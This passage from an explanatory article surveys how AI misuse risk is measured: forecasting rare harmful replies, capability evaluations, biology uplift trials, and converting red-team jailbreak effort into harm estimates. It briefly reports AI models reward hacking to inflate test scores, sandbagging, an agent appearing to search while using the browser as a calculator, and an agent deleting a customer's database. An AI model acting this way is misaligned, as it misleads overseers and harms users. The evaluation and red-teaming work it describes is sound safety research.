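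Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, so the researchers could make a forecast from a small sample and check it against a larger one. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, some as small as 100, 72% were.

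Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it gives a company false confidence. The method, which fitted a line to the top ten scores, underestimated the true risk 34% of the time. A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did so 72% of the time.

Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must typically have been off by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors averaged less than two percentage points in absolute terms. Forecasts this accurate might be good enough for choosing which weakness to fix first, but not for showing that a catastrophic failure is rarer than one in a billion.

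In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues also took a shortcut by mostly measuring the probability of one harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any replies. But real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller test, they sampled replies and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the answer. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

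### Measuring rare replies directly

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) replaces that shortcut with an estimate of how often the model gives any reply that a judge would call harmful. If such replies come up once in 10,000 tries, measuring their rate well by brute force takes tens of thousands of tries.

The researchers use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make a less safe copy of the model, which gives harmful replies much more often, and collect replies from it. They then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and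 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Their brute-force measurements also show that checking one reply per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes produce harmful replies. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply to each. When they drew 10,000 varied replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five on this test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

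False positives add up over many tries, so the judge's mistakes could account for some of this increase. But the much lower figure for Olmo suggests that such mistakes were rare, at least on Olmo's replies.

The wording of a request can also greatly affect how often a model gives a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful reply. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully to the original wording, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording. A company that tested only the original wording could have run it 100,000 times without seeing a harmful reply.

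Better estimates for single requests should also improve forecasts for unseen requests. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test because the random split left nearly every request in the second group with very similar ones in the first, and the second group was only a little over twice as large. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. The researchers tried it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

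### Where the forecasts break down

Jones and colleagues drew their test requests and their "deployment" requests from the same pool, so the two were alike by design. In practice, a company has to assume that future requests will resemble the ones it tested, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A later section discusses the second assumption.

For ordinary use, past conversations can give a rough estimate of how often a new model will misbehave. When Williams and colleagues used recent ChatGPT conversations to make such predictions, they were typically within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Predictions based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were only moderately worse, with an average error of a factor of 2.4 compared with 1.75 for the recent ones. The largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing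 to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2. The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the test environment and the real product, rather than a change in what users asked. Still, for GPT-5.4 the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. There are also no past conversations to sample for a tool that users don't have yet.

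Even a test sample from the right source can miss the requests that matter most. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examined this weakness in the Jones method with a game in which a small model has to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately hard, but 0.32% were much more effective. A test sample of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none of the effective ones. When it contained none, the line through its highest scores described only the moderately hard prompts. In a deployment of 891 prompts, effective ones almost always appeared, with scores far above the line.

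The researchers built that game to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real prompts. They took ChatGPT conversations that a public dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a forecast about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues may therefore have found a low rate of underestimates largely because one language model wrote their requests, which were probably more alike than what real people type.

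Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its highest scores fall on a line. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. The idea is odd but sensible, since a company may prefer a model whose failures it can predict. They acknowledge the danger that a model trained against a risk score may get better scores without becoming safer, and they suggest checking it with measurements that the training never used. They have tried the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

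The least realistic assumption, at least for misuse, is that attackers don't adapt. The 100,000 requests in the Jones experiments were drawn independently, so none built on an earlier response. A real fraudster who gets half an answer will build on it and share whatever works. The 1.7% forecast in the made-up example applies to the best of 100,000 independent attempts, and someone who learns from each refusal might do better in 50. Jones and colleagues note that they didn't study adaptive attackers.

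Deliberate searching has the opposite weaknesses. Jones and colleagues note that it can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. They also suggest continuing to forecast after release by tracking the highest elicitation probabilities in real traffic. The company in the phishing example could then see its assistant getting closer to writing fake bank emails before it wrote one, if the fraudsters improved their requests gradually enough for the company to notice.

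## Finding out what a model can do: capability tests and trials with people

A failure rate doesn't show how much the harmful replies would help anyone. Suppose the phishing assistant writes a fake bank email once in 1,000 requests. If the email is too clumsy to fool a customer, the company can leave the problem for later, but if it is better than most fraudsters could write, once in 1,000 may be far too often. To tell these cases apart, the company needs to run a capability evaluation on a version of the assistant that doesn't refuse.

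Developers often test what a model can do before they red-team its safeguards, since a filter against biological weapons matters little if the model can't help anyone make them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on stronger protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and called this a precaution. Tests hadn't shown that the model would give uplift to people with a basic science background, but its scores were high enough that the company could no longer confidently rule this out.

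A developer can release the same model with different sets of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. Evaluators therefore can't learn much about what a Mythos customer could do by testing Fable's safeguards, but a capability evaluation of the underlying model applies to both.

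Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

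Testing capabilities first makes less sense for harms that need no special ability. Any chatbot can say the wrong thing to a grieving user, and the Replit agent needed only ordinary permissions to delete a customer's database.

### Three claims and the tests they need

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three claims that testers might make: that a system can do something, that its safeguards hold, or that it outperforms another system. Each claim needs a different set-up. Much depends on the harness, the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that surround a model during a task.

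OpenAI recommends testing what a system can do in the strongest credible set-up, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. In the phishing example, the company's testers might give the assistant web access and examples of a bank's real emails, and let it revise its drafts. Testing it with a single prompt and none of this help would mostly show what a fraudster could get with little effort.

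To show that safeguards hold, testers need to try the strongest attack that the kind of adversary in the threat model could credibly make within a stated budget. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a custom harness to attack GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and found a single jailbreak that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A test with simple prompts might have missed it. But OpenAI warns that too large a budget can make a weakness look more likely or more severe than it is.

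To compare systems, testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. This can conflict with showing what each system can do. GPT-5.5, for instance, does better on OpenAI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) when the harness preserves important information from earlier in a long task. Results from a shared harness without that feature could still support a fair comparison, but they would understate what GPT-5.5 can do.

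OpenAI asks outside testers to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding agent, which is reasonable because many users will do the same. It also suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents, which is more questionable because a developer's harness may suit its own models best. Testers could check for this by repeating the comparison with someone else's harness.

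### How the set-up changes the score

In AISI's cyber tests, raising the token budget (the amount of text a model can read and write, measured in small pieces called tokens) from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI says testers should describe such a score as performance with that harness and budget, because the model's maximum performance is unknown.

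A low success rate can also be misleading if attempts are cheap. Suppose an agent breaks into a test network in 2% of its attempts and each attempt costs $40. The expected cost of one success is $40 / 0.02, or $2,000, which a criminal group could easily afford. OpenAI recommends considering the expected cost per success alongside the success rate when testers can measure success over repeated attempts.

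Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test, can also make a score too high. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates the longest task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task typically takes a person. It calls this the model's "time horizon". Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

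The 6-hour figure is a better estimate of the work GPT-5.4 did properly, but it may understate what the model could do. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it would have succeeded without the shortcut. Testers could find out by fixing the flaw and rerunning the task.

Contamination also inflates scores, when test items leak into a model's training text or the model finds the answers online during the test. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Testers can cause a similar problem by tuning their prompts and tools on the tasks they later use for scoring. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes keeping the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for scoring.

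Broken tasks can make a score too low or too high. A model will fail a coding task if a necessary file is missing or the official answer is wrong, but it may pass without any skill if the correct code is still in the project's history. Refusals and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, also lower capability scores. Testers have to read samples of the transcripts to notice most of these problems, and OpenAI says they should do so in every assessment.

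### Lower bounds and upper bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that capability evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but a failure means either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't draw it out, and there is no principled way to tell which. More training, better tools or a new way of prompting could turn the failure into a success.

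Their best example comes from two 2024 tests of GPT-4 Turbo, the first of which put the model's ability far below what it could do. In that test, the model exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several.

Such mistakes matter because safety cases, structured arguments that a system's risk stays below a stated level, often assume that a model can't cause harm with a capability testers never saw. Many also assume that milder "precursor" capabilities will appear first and give the developer time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart see little support for this second assumption. A single improvement in training or elicitation could produce the precursor and the dangerous capability together, or the gap between them could be shorter than the time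 between tests.

Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse. Attackers can use only the capabilities they manage to draw out, so testers don't have to find everything, as long as they find more than the attackers would. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and the ability to train a model further on dangerous tasks. But they lose most of that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations are good enough even for misuse, and they think a hostile state might outdo any tester. The exception doesn't cover an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes, because such a system might use abilities that no human had found.

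Even the lower bound is less certain than they suggest. They write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" the capability, but the first estimate for GPT-5.4 included successes that didn't reflect the ability METR wanted to measure. Somebody has to check how the model completed a task before that success can set a lower bound.

The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that a company can make a sound decision without knowing the upper limit of a model's capabilities. The company needs good reason to think that a particular kind of attacker, with given resources, would not reach a dangerous level of capability with the model. Testers can provide that reason by working at least as hard as the attacker would to elicit the model's capabilities, and the company can then leave a safety margin for what they missed.

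Suppose the phishing company will add expensive filters if the assistant would let 5% of novices succeed, and 3% succeed in its best test. If a bigger budget could raise that by 59%, as in AISI's cyber tests, the true figure might be 4.8%. That is just under the limit, so the company should probably add the filters anyway. If a better harness could raise the figure fourteenfold, as Naptime's did, no practical safety margin would be enough.

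So the disagreement depends heavily on how much improvement remains after careful testing. Naptime improved on a fairly simple set-up, and testers who have tried many good harnesses and seen the scores level off have less reason to expect such a jump. AISI's scores hadn't levelled off, and it has acknowledged that it was far from being able to claim it gets close to what a motivated attacker could draw out. The reply therefore seems convincing for novices who use a closed model, but much weaker for hostile states or for models whose weights anyone can download.

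Evaluators already report conclusions weaker than an upper bound on what a model can do. Based mainly on one machine-learning task and information from Anthropic, METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts that model below the CB-2 threshold partly because it still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. An observed weakness is more informative than a low score alone, although a user with better tools might work around it.

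### Benchmarks and experts on biological misuse

Developers use three main kinds of evidence to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Method | What it measures | What it leaves out | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level benchmark | Whether the model answers difficult questions correctly | Whether a person could act on the answers | Days |
| Expert red-teaming | How much help specialists get from the model on a realistic scenario | Usually, what they would have achieved without it | Weeks |
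| Randomised trial | What people achieve with the model, compared with similar people without it | Newer models, and people unlike the participants | Weeks to run, and often months to prepare |

AISI has used these methods in tiers. Automated tests come first, and a worrying or surprising result leads to slower work with experts and sometimes to a study with ordinary users. This saves a lot of effort, but a mistakenly low score in the first tier could mean that nobody runs the more careful tests. AISI says it is an open question how well one tier predicts the next.

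Benchmarks used to be most helpful when models did badly on them. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the trial with novices explains that companies could cite scores below those of human experts as evidence that the risk was low. Then, in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Companies can't cite a score like that as evidence of low risk, though it doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

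Benchmark questions also tend to be tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, partly because tests that use images chosen for scientific papers may omit the ambiguous results researchers see every day.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave benchmark questions to people instead of only to models. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest, either with several mid-2025 language models or with only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

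The multiple sounds more dramatic than the scores behind it. As the blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out, accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so the novices with models still got most of the answers wrong. Contamination affected the human participants too. A few found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early on one of those benchmarks. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did with the models' help, which is perhaps the most interesting result. The novices could have got good answers from the models, but they either didn't elicit them or didn't recognise them.

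In expert red-teaming for biology, specialists work through a scenario with the model and judge how much it helps. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that more than a dozen experts gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4. They found it saved meaningful time but didn't consistently offer new insights. In a separate trial, virology protocols written with this model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

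The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

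These estimates of time saved are informed guesses, since they depend on how long the work would have taken without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but wants Anthropic to clarify what result would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. The first complaint is hard to answer, because a company that hasn't decided beforehand what counts as a dangerous result can keep finding reasons why the latest one doesn't qualify.

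### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help people with almost no laboratory experience do the physical work. They randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

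Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The first task was measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, and the fifth was measuring RNA. Nobody gave participants instructions for the experiments or told them which materials to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off, so the trial measured capability and not safeguards. All participants had four hours of training in using language models. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

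The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This result is no evidence of uplift and only weak evidence against it, because the data are compatible with a large benefit or a large disadvantage. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

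The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from roughly 7% to 12%.

The secondary results suggest the models may have helped somewhat. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without. Among people who attended nearly every session, that gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The language-model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average, and more of its members reached 21 of the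 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it suggests the average benefit from mid-2025 models was modest and probably less than threefold.

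This falls far short of the fourfold improvement that Zhang and colleagues found in computer-based tasks with models from the same period. Laboratory work requires physical skills that text conveys poorly, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Participants may also have used the models badly. 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

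A third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Before assembling DNA by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces and method, a problem a computer can solve. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle.

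The notebooks showed that many of those 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the manual step could have been as high as 41%. Nobody knows how the others would have done with better advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle poorly written questions better.

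### What the trial says about newer models

Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet-only group would complete the core tasks, nearly twice the actual share. This group's result doesn't depend on which AI model is newest, so it is likely to stay useful as a baseline for newer models in future trials that use similar tasks and participants.

The trial's finding of no significant benefit shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. The participants mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The SecureBio and RAND findings give a specific reason to expect more uplift today, although only another trial could show how much. Even in 2025, Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since people could build better tools around the models or become more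 skilled at using them. The trial also didn't test whether models help experts, which is what the CB-2 threshold is about.

Repeating the trial for every new model would be impractical. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The METR post argues that staff are a bigger obstacle than money, because the established biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. It proposes running trials about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean, while companies continue to run the benchmarks on every release.

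This would leave some models in use for months before a trial could show that they were dangerous. The post describes that as tolerable only when misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. It also recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and a company that waited for an alarming result would have to withdraw its model or leave it poorly protected while it built the safeguards.

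## Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

A capability evaluation can show how much an unprotected assistant would help a fraudster, and a red team can show that its safeguards have holes. The company has to combine these results before a release, and it matters a great deal whether a hole takes five minutes or five weeks to find. An attack success rate doesn't show this well because it depends heavily on how many tries the testers allowed. The effort behind a successful attack is a more useful measure, and FAR.AI has used it to compare models.

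*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures red-team effort in hours and explains how a company could turn those hours into an estimate of harm. The researchers come from the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and elsewhere. The paper uses a hypothetical developer, so it is a detailed proposal and not evidence that any real product is safe.

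### Timing the red team

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the crime, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfil these requests, in any order and any wording, while the company records how long they take. The company grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as a version without safeguards would give).

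The result is a curve for each tester, with the hours spent evading safeguards on one axis and the requests fulfilled on the other. A curve that climbs quickly means weak safeguards. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, might have a curve that stays flat for days and then rises sharply.

Account bans complicate the timing, because testers who kept getting banned would spend much of their paid time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest letting testers carry on, telling them when they would have lost an account, and adding a penalty to their recorded time. A separate red team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the company's identity checks. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

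Suppose the phishing company's testers spend 10 hours finding ways past the filters and would have lost five accounts. If replacing each account takes three hours, the total effort is 25 hours.

The company then combines the curves into one trend and extends it past the point where the testers stopped. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this extrapolation is difficult and prefer testing that continues throughout the product's life, perhaps through a bug bounty that pays outsiders for jailbreaks.

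### From hours to extra fraud

Those 25 hours matter only if they deter people, so the company also needs to know how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The following numbers are all invented. There are 10,000 would-be fraudsters a year, of whom 20% would spend at least 10 hours on an attempt, 6% at least 35 hours and 5% at least 40. An attempt takes 40 hours without the assistant and 10 hours with an unprotected one. Safeguards add the 25 hours from the red-team exercise, so an attempt with the protected assistant takes 35 hours.

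| Situation | Hours per attempt | Fraudsters who would spend that long | Attempts a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 5% | 500 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 20% | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 35 | 6% | 600 | 100 |

The safeguards remove 1,400 of the 1,500 extra attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds and costs its victim $4,000, the added harm falls from $600,000 a year to $40,000. A company that limits added harm to $100,000 a year could release the assistant with its safeguards but not without them.

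In this example, safeguards that took 30 hours to evade would reduce the uplift to zero, because the assistant would no longer save anyone time. Strengthening them further would gain nothing. Clymer and colleagues note that experts may be able to tell that there is no uplift without any calculation when evading the safeguards plainly takes more time than the assistant would save.

The full version of the model replaces the all-or-nothing steps with smooth curves. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after t hours. The yearly risk is

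risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is this risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Only p(t) differs between the two. Experts estimate it for the world without the assistant, and capability evaluations, including trials with novices, help them estimate it for the unprotected version. The red team's results then convert the unprotected curve into the safeguarded one:

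p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests an attacker has made, Q is the number they make per hour with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the time they spend getting r requests past the safeguards. If a fraudster needs 20 requests, makes two an hour, and spends 25 hours getting them past the safeguards, then r/Q is 10 hours and E(r) is 25 hours. The fraudster is as likely to succeed after 35 hours (10 + 25) with the safeguards as after 10 hours without them.

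Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" and say that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes that an assistant affects risk only by saving time, but a real one might also make the emails more convincing, or attract people who would never have considered fraud. A company can still choose numbers that err towards overestimating the risk.

The least certain input is probably attackers' willingness to persist, which comes from surveying experts. If 8% of the fraudsters, rather than 6%, would spend 35 hours, the uplift rises to 300 attempts and the harm to $120,000, which is over the company's limit. Red-teaming would not reveal that mistake. But unlike a bare statement that "our safeguards are strong", the calculation at least shows the company which guess its decision depends on.

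### How the safety case can fail

Clymer and colleagues build these estimates into a safety case. It covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who follow one particular route to harm. Experts must first agree that no other route or kind of attacker could push the risk over the limit. For much of the case, the only evidence listed is "expert assessment", so an independent reviewer would need to examine the experts' reasoning as well as the test results.

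The requests in the test have to represent what attackers would ask for. If the phishing company's experts write only about fake bank emails, the 25 hours apply only to those, and the assistant might write fake tax demands in minutes. Crimes that can be committed in many ways are the hardest to cover. One remedy is to test requests that are unusually easy to get answered, perhaps because they resemble innocent ones. Someone who can't get help with those presumably won't get help with the rest. As with a benchmark, the engineers who build the safeguards shouldn't see the test requests. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, the company can substitute safer ones, as long as it doesn't train the safeguards more heavily on the substitutes than on the real requests.

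Red-teamers also have to be at least as able and motivated as the attackers. Unmotivated testers are a particular problem for this method, because every hour they waste makes the safeguards look stronger. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards, paying them a wage plus a bonus for success, and dropping those who do much worse than their peers. None should own shares in the company, since shareholders gain from a release. They should have whatever an attacker could get, including a cash budget, other AI models and any jailbreak posted online.

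However, even excellent contractors are few in number, while a popular product may have millions of users. The safety case requires testers to be better *on average* than individual novices, but a single unusually lucky or talented user could find a jailbreak and publish it, and everyone else could then use it with little effort. In the invented example, E(r) would drop from 25 hours to a few minutes, and nearly all of the 1,500 extra attempts would return.

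The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the product. This premise fails if the company loosens a filter after customers complain, or turns it off for a business whose staff are less trustworthy than it assumed. The test can also distort how a safeguard works. The hypothetical developer retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. In that time, a real novice could use only a few answers before having to act on them, whereas a tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole list of requests in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer retrain during the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. The model also has to behave in the test as it would in real use.

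Finally, the company has to respond to new attacks before they do much damage. The hypothetical developer allows itself a month to repair its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant. To test whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attempts at large-scale harm take so long that most attackers would still be partway through.

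Phishing is much faster, so the phishing company couldn't count on such a delay. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, a month without working safeguards would lead to about 125 extra attempts instead of the usual eight. One such month would raise the year's harm from $40,000 to about $87,000, and two would raise it to about $133,000, which is over the limit. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Their argument also doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

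### How long experts have needed

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes measurements of the effort needed to bypass safeguards against biological misuse. The institute tested two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one and more than seven hours for the other, roughly 40 times as long. The faster jailbreak relied on a publicly known weakness, while the slower one required a new attack.

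This is good evidence that a company can make its safeguards much harder to beat, but weaker evidence of a general trend, since it compares only two models. By then, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and progress was uneven. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

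More capable models weren't reliably safer either. Scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work companies put into their defences. Two of the four models that FAR.AI attacked in July 2026 withstood the attacks, so that work may have strengthened defences further since then.

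The phishing company should probably give more weight to the 10-minute figure than the seven-hour one, because fraud is not among the most heavily defended subjects. With 10 minutes in place of 25 hours, the company's safeguards would barely reduce the uplift. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop such an attack, but that extra time offers little protection once someone has shared one.

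The institute's figures can't replace a risk estimate either. They measure how long it takes to get a model to comply, and the institute warns that the model's answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. In the uplift model, the figures give only E(r), and somebody still has to estimate the other terms.

### Results before and after safeguards

The invented example needed two tests of the same assistant, one with its safeguards and one without. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report the results of both. Suppose two companies each announce an uplift of 100 attempts with safeguards on. Customers and regulators who saw only that figure could not tell that, without safeguards, one product would add 1,500 attempts and the other 120. If a thief stole the weights or a universal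 jailbreak spread, the harm from the first product would become 15 times as great, while the harm from the second would rise by a fifth.

Reporting only the result of testing without safeguards makes a well-protected product look as dangerous as an unprotected one. Bowen and colleagues describe what the two results together would imply for a release.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
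|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses harmful requests | Probably safe to release, even with downloadable weights |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model |
| Dangerous capability found | Refuses harmful requests | May be safe as a restricted online service, if the company protects the weights from theft |
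| Dangerous capability found | Often complies | Not safe to release in any form without stronger safeguards |

The table is only as reliable as the tests behind it. "No dangerous capability found" may mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Bowen and colleagues point out that tests with safeguards on set only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because somebody may always invent a better attack. Clymer and colleagues want an upper bound from the same kind of testing, which they can get only by adding the premises about skilled testers and quick repairs.

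When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, few included results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had published detailed comparisons for its o1 model. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, while Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version of its models without specifying how often it still refused. Meta wrote one sentence saying it had found no meaningful uplift. Outside evaluators mostly tested versions with safeguards, possibly because companies gave them nothing else.

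Publishing a detailed account of what an unprotected model can do might help people who want to do harm, so Bowen and colleagues would let companies give the details to government bodies and tell the public only whether a model had crossed certain thresholds. Companies often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so an unprotected version may not exist, and they would have to build one for the test. That seems reasonable to ask of a company that says its product is safe because of its safeguards, since it can't otherwise know how much they contribute. Reports have become more thorough since that review. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections on capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards.

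### When the tests say no

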